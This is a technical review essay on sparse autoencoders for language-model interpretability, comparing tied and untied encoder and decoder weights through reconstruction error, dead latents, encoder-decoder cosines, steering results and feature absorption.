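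A feature whose direction lies between those of two others is especially hard to isolate. If we add a third feature with direction $d_3 = (0, 1)$ to the earlier pair, $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $d_2 = 0.6\,d_1 + 0.8\,d_3$. Any encoder direction that responds positively to $d_2$ must therefore also respond positively to $d_1$ or $d_3$. The encoder direction $e_2 = (0, 1.25)$, which isolated feature 2 when there were only two features, now responds to feature 3 at 1.25 and to feature 2 at only 1.

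O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an encoder made of one matrix and a nonlinearity can't recover every sparse code if there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together. This holds even in cases where a search could recover them all. An SAE's amortisation gap is the reconstruction accuracy it loses by not searching, and untying can narrow this gap but not close it. The proof is about recovering every possible sparse code, so an encoder may still do well on the combinations that usually occur. But the gap was also noticeable on ordinary samples in one of their tests, which drew codes from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time, and gave each method the true dictionary. An encoder with an extra hidden layer produced codes that correlated almost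 10% better with the true ones than a standard SAE encoder did, and a search did best.

### Moving the dictionary instead of the encoder

So far the dictionary has been fixed at the true directions. In practice an SAE learns its dictionary, and tied training pushes overlapping directions apart.

In the two-feature example, suppose a tied SAE with no bias learns the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are perpendicular, so it reconstructs both inputs exactly. But the second direction is 37° away from the true $d_2$. When only feature 2 is present, latent 1 fires at 0.6 and latent 2 at 0.8, so latent 1 doesn't represent only feature 1.

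This wrong dictionary still gives a tied SAE a lower training loss than the true one. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 and the two inputs equally common, its average loss is 0.12, whereas a tied SAE that keeps the true directions can't get below about 0.17, even with the best bias. An untied SAE with the true dictionary and the encoder directions $e_1$ and $e_2$ has a loss of 0.10, so in this example untying the weights removes the incentive to learn the wrong dictionary.

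Costa and Tolooshams looked for this pressure in SAEs trained on a real model, using the layer 8 residual stream of Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with about 40 active per token. They started with tied, unit-length weights and no bias, then tested three changes separately: adding a bias, letting the encoder directions change length, and untying the weights. They repeated this for four kinds of SAE, which differ in how they choose the active latents or in their training objective.

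In the fully tied SAEs, latents that often fired strongly together had decoder directions that were close to perpendicular or pointed slightly away from each other, even though overlap across the whole dictionary grew during training. As the paper's theory predicts, the pressure to separate acts on pairs that are active together. In the untied SAEs, many of the pairs that fired together had decoder directions with a positive overlap, but the encoder direction of one was nearly perpendicular to the decoder direction of the other. This is the same pattern as $e_1$ and $e_2$, in an SAE with thousands of latents.

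Nobody knows the true feature directions in Pythia-160M, so the experiment can't show which dictionary is closer to them. If related features point in similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues believe, the tied SAEs were pushing them apart. But the positive overlaps in the untied SAEs could come partly from training. Costa and Tolooshams don't treat overlap as a sign of good or bad quality.

The encoder affects which dictionary an SAE learns, and replacing the encoder after training may not fix a poor dictionary. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) froze the dictionaries of trained SAEs and replaced their encoders with an iterative search. The resulting codes were still worse than those from a method that had used the search while learning its own dictionary. A researcher who trains a tied SAE and then fits a separate encoder to it could face the same problem.

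### The worry about expressive power

The extra freedom of a separate encoder might also be harmful. Soon after the two 2023 papers came out, Robert Huben, a co-author of the paper that used tied weights, compared their methods in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*. In the discussion that followed, a reader asked whether untied weights were good because they are more expressive, or bad because they make an SAE more likely to exploit its nonlinearity.

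Another co-author of the tied paper doubted that more expressive power was always better. Anthropic had reportedly tried dictionaries based on a stronger search, which reconstructed activations better at the same sparsity but worked less well overall. Sparse latents might therefore stop being interpretable if the encoder became too powerful, though the co-author said this still needed rigorous testing. The co-author was also unconvinced by the argument for tying. An untied latent can take the dot product with feature A's direction and subtract some of the dot product with feature B's, which removes false signals when the two directions overlap but the features never occur together. The encoder direction $e_1$ does this because it equals $1.56\,d_1 - 0.94\,d_2$.

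Huben replied by asking why, if the aim is just to find any sparse code, one shouldn't also make the encoder deeper or give it a smoother activation function. Huben had no firm answer, but suggested that an SAE probably doesn't need much nonlinearity, because the model reads from the residual stream with linear operations. Huben also thought that the interpretability measures of the time were too crude to show whether tied or untied weights were better.

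Bricken and colleagues avoided stronger search methods, and untying stays within that limit because computing an untied latent still takes only one dot product, as it does for an MLP neuron. An MLP neuron also has separate input and output weights, so an untied SAE resembles an MLP more closely in this respect than a tied one does. Still, a model that could read feature 1 with $e_1$ may not do so, and an untied encoder might pick out a combination that no later layer uses.

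O'Neill and colleagues tested the concern that stronger encoders find unnatural features. They trained three models with 16,896 latents each on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small: an SAE, an SAE with a hidden layer in its encoder, and a sparse coding model that searches for each code. For 500 latents per model, GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each latent from text that activated it, and a second copy of GPT-4o used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the latent. The median prediction score, out of 1, was 0.83 for the SAE with the deeper encoder and about 0.6 for each of the other two.

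So a stronger encoder doesn't have to make latents harder to interpret, and an untied encoder is a much smaller change than the one they tested. They did not explain why the deeper encoder scored so well, and they suspect that poor training limited the search method's performance. Their test measures only whether a person or a model can describe when a latent fires. A latent could score highly even if the rest of GPT-2 never used the information it detects.

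## What tying costs in reconstruction, sparsity and dead latents

If features overlap unevenly, a tied SAE should reconstruct activations less accurately than an untied one. Two experiments from 2026 compared the two kinds by training them side by side on language-model activations. In both, the tied SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately but had fewer dead latents, which are latents that never fire on the data.

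An SAE can usually lower its reconstruction error by activating more latents, so error and sparsity have to be judged together. A tied and an untied SAE with the same L1 coefficient may end up with different L0s, so researchers train each kind at several coefficients and compare errors where the L0s match. An SAE that keeps only the $k$ largest activations has an L0 of $k$ by design, so any harm from tying has to appear as higher reconstruction error.

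### What the 2023 papers measured

Cunningham and colleagues reported in a footnote that tying caused no loss on the residual stream and some loss on MLP activations, but they gave no figures for either. They added in an appendix that dead latents were a serious problem in MLP layers after the first few. In a tied SAE with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents might fire often enough for the automated interpretability test, which skipped any latent whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of 50,000 text fragments. They had already begun to use separate encoder and decoder matrices for MLP layers, and more latents survived.

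They don't explain why MLP activations are harder. One possible reason is that these activations are mostly positive or close to zero. Directions that add up to such vectors tend to have mostly positive entries, and two vectors with only positive entries can't have a negative dot product. Most interference would then be positive, and a ReLU removes only negative interference. So a tied latent would need a strongly negative bias to stay inactive when its feature is absent, and a latent for a rare or weak feature might never fire.

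We can learn little about tying from the clearest reconstruction figure in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, a rise in perplexity from 25 to 40 at layer 2 of Pythia-70M. That is a rise of 0.47 in cross-entropy, the natural logarithm of perplexity. The paper gives no matching figure for an untied SAE, and an untied SAE in one of the 2026 experiments raised cross-entropy by a similar amount, 0.49, at a nearby layer of the same model.

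Bricken and colleagues don't offer a controlled test either. They say they give no rigorous ablations (experiments that remove one change at a time) because they made their changes to the standard autoencoder at different times and the changes can interact. They do list the changes in rough order of importance, with the learned offset first, untying second and the treatment of dead latents third.

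One might hope to learn something by comparing the two projects with each other, but they differed in much more than tying.

| | Tied project | Untied project |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, with 6 and 24 layers | A custom model with one layer |
| Main activations studied | Residual stream | MLP neurons |
| Learned offset | None | Subtracted at the input, added at the output |
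| Encoder and decoder directions at the start | Identical | Random |
| Dead latents | Left alone | Resampled at four points in training |
| Training vectors | 5 to 50 million, used 1 to 3 times each | 8 billion, used once each |

Huben's *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, which covers most of these differences, puts the tied project's training set at 10 million tokens.

At least two of the differences, the amount of training data and the use of resampling, matter on their own. Bricken and colleagues found that more training data made latents subjectively "sharper" and easier to interpret, and that resampling lowered the training loss and produced more latents that were likely to be interpretable. Although their SAE is untied, resampling restarts a dead latent with its encoder and decoder both pointing in the direction of an input that the SAE reconstructs badly.

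The two projects' reconstruction scores aren't comparable either. Replacing the residual stream with a reconstruction exposes later layers to every error, because everything they receive passes through the stream, while replacing MLP activations changes only what one MLP block adds to it. Differences between the two sets of results reflect the combined effect of tying and at least six other choices.

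### Tied and untied SAEs trained side by side

Brzozowski and Chung (2026) ran the broader of the two direct tests in *Aligned Training*. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on residual stream activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, using 50 million tokens of text. They compared the SAEs at matched L0 by measuring how much of the activations' variance each one explained and how well the language model could still predict text from the reconstructions. Tying made reconstruction worse on both language models. They plot the gap as curves and don't state its size.

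This conflicts with the 2023 report of no loss on the residual stream, possibly because of dictionary size. Cunningham and colleagues got their main interpretability results from dictionaries with twice as many latents as dimensions. Brzozowski and Chung's dictionaries had about 21 times as many latents as dimensions for Pythia-160M and 7 times as many for Gemma. A larger dictionary can contain more clusters of similar directions, as when one base64 latent became three, and tying should hurt most in those clusters. Cunningham and colleagues may also have missed a small loss.

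*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026), which is mainly about saving memory, gives exact figures for a smaller test. An expander SAE is tied, and each latent's direction can be nonzero in only a few coordinates of the activation, which a random mask picks before training. For comparison, Mendoza-Smith also trained a tied SAE with no mask and an ordinary untied SAE.

All of these SAEs had 4,096 latents, kept the 64 largest latent activations on each input, and were trained on the layer 3 residual stream of Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions. The table gives averages, usually over three training runs. Relative error is the length of the reconstruction error divided by the length of the original activation. "Loss recovered" is 1 if the language model predicts text as well from the reconstruction as from the original activation, and 0 if it does no better than with the activation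 set to zero.

| SAE | Relative error | Loss recovered | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untied | 0.342 | 0.947 | 0.6% |
| Tied | 0.388 | 0.937 | 0.3% |
| Tied, mask leaves 200 coordinates | 0.415 | 0.902 | 0.7% |
| Tied, mask leaves 7 coordinates | 0.541 | 0.817 | 0.1% |
| Tied, pruned to 200 coordinates and retrained | 0.363 | 0.934 | 0.4% |

The first two rows show the effect of tying. The paper's labels can be confusing, because it calls the untied model "Dense-SAE" but uses a tied dense model in the appendices on feature novelty and pruning. The storage figures confirm that Dense-SAE is untied. It takes up 16,402 kibibytes, enough for two matrices of 4,096 by 512 four-byte numbers, while the tied SAE without a mask takes up 8,210, enough for one.

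Tying raised the relative error by 0.046, or about 13%. The untied SAE's reconstruction adds about 0.49 to the model's cross-entropy, and the tied SAE's adds about 0.59, about a fifth more. The difference in loss recovered is only 0.010 because that metric compares the added loss with the effect of setting the whole residual stream to zero, which raises cross-entropy from 3.44 to 12.73. Perplexity is 31 for the original model, 51 with the untied SAE and 56 with the tied SAE.

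The masked SAEs do worse still, partly because of tying and partly because of the mask. With 200 coordinates per direction, their relative error is 0.073 higher than the untied SAE's. Tying accounts for 0.046 of this and the mask for 0.027. Tying lowers loss recovered by 0.010, and the mask lowers it by another 0.035. Mendoza-Smith also trained masked SAEs on larger language models, where they did much worse than untied ones, but we can't separate the effects of tying and the mask without an unmasked tied SAE for those models.

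### How far to trust the measured gap

The SAEs in the first two rows had the same data, optimiser, number of latents and number of active latents. Mendoza-Smith describes the untied SAE as starting from a tied initialisation, so it wasn't handicapped by a random start. The gap in relative error is almost six times the standard error of the tied SAE's average.

The main weakness is the small amount of training data. Mendoza-Smith used 200,000 activation vectors, 250 times fewer than Brzozowski and Chung, and trained on each about six times. With so little data, the untied SAE's extra weights could overfit, which would make tying look better than it is. The data also contains few examples of rare features, including the narrow, closely related ones that an untied encoder should be good at telling apart.

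The pruned SAE in the last row suggests that the amount of training mattered. Mendoza-Smith took a trained tied SAE, kept the 200 largest entries of each direction and trained those for another 5,000 steps, as many as in the original run. With fewer than half the weights, the pruned SAE had a relative error of 0.363, lower than the full tied SAE's 0.388. Either the full SAE needed more training or it had more weights than the data could support. Loss recovered did not improve, and the untied SAE had no second round of training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a longer run would shrink the gap between tied and untied SAEs.

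In this test, tying also fixes the length of each encoder direction, because the decoder directions have length one. An untied SAE can shorten an encoder direction to compensate when interference inflates the latent's reading. Some of the 0.046 may therefore come from the fixed length rather than the angle between encoder and decoder. Brzozowski and Chung avoid this problem by letting decoder lengths vary and weighting the L1 penalty by them. Their tied SAEs could adjust how steeply each latent responds, but still reconstructed less accurately than untied ones.

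In another ablation, Rajamanoharan and colleagues untied the weights shared between the two halves of their Gated SAE's encoder. This "untied" version did slightly worse, despite its greater expressive power. The ablation doesn't test tying between the encoder and decoder, but it does show that giving an SAE more freedom doesn't guarantee a better one after training.

### What happens to sparsity

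None of these experiments shows how many more latents a tied SAE would have to activate to match an untied one's reconstruction. The most direct claim comes from a commenter on the blog post *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, who called untied weights "a weird hack" but said that SAEs for real problems become much less sparse without them. The commenter gave no data. The post's author thought the reduction in sparsity was likely, but wasn't sure it would be bad.

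The post gives a small example of the tradeoff, using ten artificial features in nine dimensions with overlaps of about 0.1 in either direction. A tied SAE learned all ten directions correctly, but its reconstruction error stayed above zero, as one would expect when a bias has to cancel interference. However, the experiment also used a larger L1 coefficient than the post's earlier experiment without overlaps. The L1 penalty shrinks activations by itself, so the remaining error can't be attributed to tying alone.

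### Why tying can keep latents alive

A latent that never fires adds nothing to the reconstruction and gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. This is true of both tied and untied SAEs, so tying can't revive a dead latent, but it may stop latents from dying. While a tied latent is firing, any update that moves its decoder direction towards some group of inputs also makes it respond more strongly to them. In an untied SAE, the encoder direction can drift away from the inputs that the decoder direction would help to reconstruct.

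Mendoza-Smith gives a similar explanation for the low number of dead latents in expander SAEs. In that experiment, about 12 of 4,096 latents were dead in the tied SAE and 25 in the untied one, a small difference in absolute terms. Both SAEs used resampling, which would have removed much of any larger difference. Dead latents can be far more common without an effective remedy. Brzozowski and Chung report that about 20% of latents were dead in their standard untied SAEs with 4,096 latents. In their comparison with 16,384 latents, tying reduced the number of dead latents on both language models, so the untied SAEs reconstructed more accurately with fewer working latents. A looser constraint on the encoder and decoder improved both reconstruction and the number of working latents.

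An untied SAE can get part of this benefit from tied initialisation, which means starting with matching encoder and decoder directions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a 2024 study of untied SAEs, attributes most of its reduction in dead latents to tied initialisation combined with an auxiliary loss, an extra training term that gives dead latents something to learn from. Tied initialisation also "substantially" lowered the reconstruction error in an SAE with about 128,000 latents trained on GPT-2 Small. A tied SAE always starts with matching directions, so comparing it with an untied SAE that starts from random ones measures the effect of initialisation as well as tying, and makes untying look worse than it would with tied initialisation.

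These results are the opposite of what Cunningham and colleagues saw in MLP layers, where separate matrices kept more latents alive. Both 2026 experiments used the residual stream, so the effect may depend on the kind of activation. If positive interference forces tied latents in MLP layers to have strongly negative biases, that could outweigh the benefit of matching directions. Nobody has published a controlled comparison on MLP activations to test this.

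Counts of dead latents also depend on how researchers define "dead". Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that fired on roughly one token in ten million and were almost never interpretable. They regard these latents as dead for practical purposes, although a count over enough text would classify them as live. Mendoza-Smith checked only 5,000 held-out tokens, so a latent this rare would look dead.

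### The larger loss from not searching

An untied encoder still has a large amortisation gap. Mendoza-Smith measured it by freezing the dictionary of the untied SAE and replacing its encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit. This search builds up a code one latent at a time:

1. Take the part of the activation that the code doesn't yet explain, which at the start is all of it apart from the decoder's offset.
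2. Find the decoder direction with the largest dot product with that remainder, and add its latent to the code.
3. Recalculate the strengths of all the chosen latents together, so that they fit the activation as closely as possible.
4. Subtract the new reconstruction from the activation and repeat, until 64 latents are active.

In the one trained SAE tested, the search lowered the relative error by 21%, from 0.343 to 0.270. Both methods used the same dictionary and number of active latents, so the difference comes entirely from how they choose the latents and set their strengths. This difference of 0.073 is larger than the 0.046 difference between the tied and untied SAEs.

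Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing better latents. In the masked SAE with 7 coordinates per direction, the trained encoder had a relative error of 0.570 when run at reduced numerical precision. Mendoza-Smith tried picking all 64 latents at once by their dot products with the activation, as a tied encoder without a bias would, and then fitting their strengths. This reduced the error only slightly, to 0.546. Picking the latents one at a time reduced it to 0.458.

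Searching also helps to show whether a tied SAE's weakness lies in its encoder or its dictionary. For the masked SAE with 200 coordinates, the search cut the error from 0.415 to 0.344, almost exactly the untied SAE's error with its ordinary encoder. But the same search improved the untied SAE by just as much, so its lead stayed at about 0.07. If the encoder had been the main problem, the lead should have shrunk. The masked SAE's dictionary therefore seems to be worse at reconstruction, although either the mask or tied training could be responsible. Mendoza-Smith doesn't report a search on the unmasked tied dictionary, which would separate the two.

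The search is too slow to replace the encoder in everyday use. On a CPU, it processed about 3 tokens per second with the untied dictionary, compared with 67,000 for the encoder. An optimised GPU version reached 207 tokens per second, compared with more than 2 million for the encoder. Untying is attractive even though a search reconstructs much better, because it recovers some of the lost accuracy and keeps the encoder's speed.

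### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair test of tying compares tied and untied SAEs at the same L0, trained on the same data, with enough data that neither is still improving quickly. The initialisation and the treatment of dead latents should also match, since both affect the results. The experimenter then has to choose whether to match the number of latents or the number of weights.

Both 2026 comparisons gave the tied and untied SAEs the same number of latents, which tests whether a second matrix improves an SAE with a given number of latents. The untied SAE then has about twice as many weights. For someone with limited memory, it is more useful to know whether to use the extra weights for a separate encoder or for more latents.

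Mendoza-Smith trained tied and untied SAEs with equal numbers of weights, but these were much smaller than the SAEs in the main experiment. The largest tied SAE had 1,600 latents and the largest untied one had 800. The paper's discussion compares them only with masked SAEs, not with each other. Even with the same number of weights, a tied SAE does about twice as much arithmetic on each activation, because it has twice as many latents.

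## How far trained encoder and decoder directions differ

The angle between a latent's encoder and decoder directions in an untied SAE gives some idea of how much training separated them, since it could have left them identical. Researchers usually report this angle as a cosine similarity, the dot product of the two directions after scaling each to length one. In a tied SAE, the cosine is 1 for every latent. For two random directions in 2,048 dimensions, it is typically within a few hundredths of zero.

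### The measurements

Nanda's median of 0.5 comes from *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), a replication of work by Bricken and colleagues. Nanda trained an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L1 penalty on the 2,048 MLP neurons of a one-layer model. The median excludes latents that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, which made up about 60% of the dictionary. The remaining latents' cosines clustered around 0.5, with an apparent second cluster near 0.75 that Nanda could not explain.

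*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reports a mean of 0.57 for an SAE with 9,216 latents, 64 of them active on each input. The SAE's inputs were text embeddings, not activations from inside a language model. Each embedding is a list of 1,536 numbers that an OpenAI model produced to represent the whole abstract of a machine learning paper.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) measures the cosine between encoder and decoder directions in two public collections of SAEs trained on the residual stream. In Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, the mean cosine for a layer is about 0.8, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. In Llama Scope's SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, the means are well below Gemma's at every depth. The Llama SAEs have twice as many latents as the Gemma ones and were trained on a different language model, so the comparison doesn't show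 why their cosines are lower.

### What interference alone would require

If an encoder direction differs from its decoder direction only because it cancels interference, the cosine between them depends on how crowded the dictionary is around that latent.

Suppose a latent has a unit-length decoder direction $d_i$, and its encoder completely removes interference from a set of other decoder directions. We can split $d_i$ into two perpendicular parts, $d_i = p + r$, where $p$ is the closest match to $d_i$ that any combination of the other directions can produce, and $r$ is the remainder. Let $R^2 = \|p\|^2$. As in linear regression, $R^2$ is the share of $d_i$'s squared length that the other directions can reproduce, so $\|r\|^2 = 1 - R^2$.

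The encoder direction $e_i$ must have a dot product of 1 with $d_i$ and 0 with each of the others. The shortest vector that does this is $r/\|r\|^2$, which has length $1/\|r\|$. Its cosine with $d_i$ is therefore

$$\cos(e_i, d_i) = \frac{e_i \cdot d_i}{\|e_i\|\,\|d_i\|} = \|r\| = \sqrt{1 - R^2}.$$

In the earlier example of two features with an overlap of 0.6, $R^2$ is 0.36 and the cosine is 0.8. The table applies the formula to the measured values. The last column gives the overlap a single neighbour would need to cause the whole difference.

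| Measurement | Cosine | $R^2$ needed | Overlap with a single neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda, MLP neurons | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| *Disentangling Dense Embeddings*, text embeddings | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Liu and Deng, Gemma 2 9B, early layers | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Liu and Deng, Gemma 2 9B, typical layer | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

An overlap of 0.87 means that two decoder directions are only 30° apart. It seems unlikely that half of Nanda's regularly firing latents have a neighbour that close, but many weak overlaps can lower the cosine just as much. In $n$ dimensions, $k$ random directions can reproduce a share $k/n$ of another direction on average, if $k$ is below $n$. With 2,048 neurons, cancelling 1,536 unrelated directions would therefore also bring the cosine down to 0.5. No encoder direction could cancel all the others. About 6,500 latents fired regularly, and that many directions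 can normally reproduce $d_i$ completely, which leaves no $r$ to detect.

A reader of Nanda's post calculated that the squared overlap between the regularly firing latents averaged about 0.002, four times the figure for random directions. We can't tell from the average whether a typical latent overlaps strongly with one other latent or weakly with many.

The formula fits the earlier finding from *Disentangling Dense Embeddings* that latents with closer neighbours have lower cosines, but that correlation was slight. If interference explains the mean of 0.57, most of the variation between latents must come from something other than the nearest neighbour. A better test would be to calculate $R^2$ for each latent, using the directions that interfere with it most, and check whether the cosines follow the formula.

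### Does a difference mean that the weights should not be tied?

Nanda took the median of 0.5 as evidence that the encoder and decoder do different things and "should not be tied". *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* also concluded from its own results that untied weights are important.

The measurements support the weaker claim that separating the two directions can lower the training loss. The text-embedding SAE gives the clearer evidence, because its encoder and decoder directions started out parallel and training reduced their mean cosine from 1 to 0.57. Bricken and colleagues used PyTorch's default random initialisation, which gives cosines near zero. If Nanda did the same, training raised the median cosine from near zero to 0.5, and we don't know whether a longer run would have raised it further.

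The loss rewards accurate reconstruction and sparse activations, and an encoder may improve both by responding to something other than the feature its decoder represents. A lower loss therefore doesn't mean that the latents match the network's features better. Feature absorption, in which a general latent doesn't fire when a more specific one does, is one suspected case. Inferring better latents from a lower loss would also justify almost any extra freedom, such as the deeper encoder that Huben asked about, because training would probably use that too.

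Some of the difference may not lower the loss. Let $u$ be a unit vector perpendicular to $d_i$ along which the activations never vary. An encoder direction of $d_i + 1.73u$ has a cosine of 0.5 with $d_i$, but the $1.73u$ term adds the same amount to the latent's input every time, so the bias can subtract it and the latent behaves exactly like a tied one. Real activations probably vary at least slightly in every direction, but where they vary very little, removing whatever the random initialisation put there would barely lower the loss, so training may not remove it.

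Brzozowski and Chung provide evidence that ordinary training makes poor use of some of the freedom that untied weights allow. They measured the plain dot product $e_i \cdot d_i$, which they call the alignment score. A latent's encoder and decoder directions can have a low cosine either because the encoder tilts to cancel interference or because it barely detects the direction the latent writes. The alignment score is 1 when the encoder cancels interference perfectly, however far it tilts, and near 0 in the second case.

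In all the modern kinds of SAE that Brzozowski and Chung examined, the scores formed two groups, with many latents near 1 and a substantial fraction near 0. They suspect that the latents near 0 are artefacts of training. Latents with higher scores were more likely to have a close match in another SAE (a correlation of 0.65) and were somewhat easier to interpret (0.32). The looser constraint mentioned earlier, which improved reconstruction, forces every score to 1. An untied SAE can represent any solution that meets this constraint, so ordinary training could have found one, but it reached a worse solution.

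For deciding whether to tie weights, the side-by-side experiments described earlier are better evidence than any cosine, at least on reconstruction.

### Rare latents, weight penalties and random seeds

In the rarely firing latents that Nanda left out, the encoder and decoder directions differed for reasons unrelated to separating similar features. Nearly all the encoder directions were the same, with 97.5% having a cosine above 0.95 with the group's average, while the decoder directions varied widely. On one input, 95% of these latents fired together, and removing the whole group lowered the share of the model's loss that the SAE recovered only from 92% to 91%. Because these latents made up 60% of the dictionary, the median cosine between encoder and decoder directions over all latents would probably have been well below 0.5.

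A commenter suggested that these latents were on their way to becoming dead. When a useless latent fires, the L1 penalty pushes its encoder towards whatever direction fires least often, which may be the same direction for all of them. The reconstruction error pushes its decoder towards the direction that harms reconstruction least, and nothing keeps the two directions aligned. The commenter also found that the alignment scores of rare latents were spread roughly evenly around zero, both in Nanda's SAE and in a plot by Bricken and colleagues. In that plot, frequently firing latents scored close to 1. Nanda found the explanation persuasive, although a second SAE with a different random seed learned almost the same shared encoder direction, which suggests that the direction depends on something in the language model.

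A penalty on the size of the weights should raise the cosines between encoder and decoder directions. If an encoder direction has a dot product of 1 with a unit-length decoder direction, its length is 1 divided by the cosine. At a cosine of 0.5, the encoder direction is twice as long as it would be if the two matched, so a penalty on its squared weights is four times as large.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tested such a penalty on the layer 3 residual stream of Pythia-70M, and the effect depended on how the SAE enforced sparsity. In SAEs that kept a fixed number of latents active on each input, the penalty produced a group of latents with high cosines, while most of the others shrank to nothing. The cosines generally moved lower, with no separate group, when the SAE chose its active latents across a whole batch of inputs. The simple argument about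 length therefore doesn't predict the result for every kind of SAE. Comparisons of cosines between collections, such as Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, need similar caution.

Results in the same paper suggest that encoder directions depend more on the random seed than decoder directions do. Its SAEs were trained on images of handwritten digits with three random seeds, using tied initialisation and no weight penalty. About 48% of latents had a decoder direction that matched one from another seed with a cosine above 0.7. Only 1.7% passed a stricter test, which also required the encoder directions to match and allowed each latent only one partner. Because of the one-partner rule, differences between the encoders may not account for the whole drop.

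*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that sparsity mainly determines the encoder directions and meaning mainly determines the decoder directions. Part of its evidence is that both are at large angles to the inputs, between 82° and 88°. Angles that large would be expected even if both directions matched a feature exactly, so they aren't evidence of what determined either direction. For example, an activation made of 64 equally strong, perpendicular features is at 83° to each of them.

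### Reading a latent in two directions

Whatever causes the difference, interpreting an untied latent means looking at both the encoder vector, which detects what triggers the latent, and the decoder vector, which the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* recommends comparing decoder directions to find redundant latents, on the grounds that these directions carry the meaning. This comparison would miss the redundancy among Nanda's rare latents, which nearly all detect the same thing but have different decoder directions. It would count them as thousands of separate latents.

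Liu and Deng treat each latent as a pair of directions and interpret both using the language model's weights, without running any text through it. They multiply the encoder direction by the embedding matrix, which the model uses to turn each input token into a vector. This scores every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens should be the ones that activate the latent. They then apply the model's final normalisation step to the decoder direction and multiply it by the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final vector into scores for the next token. The highest-scoring tokens here are the ones the latent makes more likely.

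In this analysis, a latent is called "semantic" if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and have similar embeddings, and if its scores concentrate on a few tokens. The threshold for each criterion is the median value in one chosen layer. Averaged over layers, about 26% of latents in Gemma 2 9B pass when judged by their decoder directions, and 25% by their encoder directions. Both pass rates are high in the first and last layers and lower in between.

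The results for Llama 3.1 8B are very different. Almost no latents in the early layers pass when judged by their decoder directions, but more than half pass in the last. When the encoder directions are used instead, very many latents pass in the early layers and almost none after the first third of the model. Early latents seem to recognise input tokens and late ones to predict output tokens, so a researcher who looked only at the decoder would find hardly any semantic latents in the early layers.

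This doesn't show that the SAE needs two directions, because Llama has separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Even a tied latent would get two different lists of tokens from its one direction. Gemma uses the same matrix for both steps, which makes it a cleaner test of the SAE. Its pass rates are similar in the two analyses across depth, although different latents within a layer could pass each analysis. To distinguish between the two explanations in Llama, one could multiply the decoder directions by the embedding matrix and check whether the early latents still pass.

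Liu and Deng also tested whether their predictions hold when the model runs. They set a semantic latent's activation to zero and measured the change in the score of the token it should promote most. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer. The median change was at most 0.13 for other latents that fired at the same position and had decoder directions of similar length. Setting the activation to zero removes only what the decoder adds, so the test supports the decoder analysis but, as Liu and Deng point out, doesn't test the encoder analysis. For the encoder, they rely on a language model's judgment that the top tokens share a meaning, which doesn't establish that those tokens activate the latent.

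The difference between encoder and decoder directions matters in steering, where researchers add a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream to change what the model writes. They usually choose the latent by a description of the text that activates it, and the encoder determines which text does. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* found that steering with latents from an SAE trained without a weight penalty moved the output towards the described concept in only 6.3% of trials. The correlation between the accuracy of a latent's description and steering success was just 0.06. With the penalty, the success rate was 13.0% and the correlation 0.14.

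Better agreement between the two directions could explain part of the improvement, but the penalty also eliminated about 90% of the latents. The paper attributes the improvement mainly to that pruning, though it did not test a smaller SAE without the penalty. The 13.0% also covers only the 185 of 300 sampled latents for which the describing model produced a valid explanation, whereas all 300 had one in the SAE without the penalty.

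## Whether a free encoder distorts the features it detects

Bricken and colleagues took the offset between encoder and decoder directions as a sign that an untied SAE can distinguish similar features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that the same kind of offset can hide a feature. In what they call feature absorption, a latent that seems to represent a general feature, such as "starts with S", does not fire on some inputs where that feature is present. A more specific latent fires on those inputs, and its decoder direction includes some of the general feature's direction.

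### The word "short"

Spelling is a convenient test because the right answers are known. Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of a word, after examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and recorded the residual stream at the word itself. For each letter they trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes the dot product of the activation with a learned direction and compares it to a threshold. They then searched the Gemma Scope SAEs for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

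In one SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 fires on most words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 would mean that it fired on every such word and nothing else. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of that of latent 6510. However, latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses that contribution by setting latents to zero one at a time and measuring how far the score for the letter S fell relative to other letters. Latent 1085 had an effect above 6, while every other latent's was well below 0.5. The effect disappeared when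 they first removed the probe's direction from latent 1085.

To count such cases, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but all the main latents for the letter missed. A word counted as absorbed if one other latent had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect on the model's answer at least 1.0 larger than any other latent's. This strict test misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent fires weakly.

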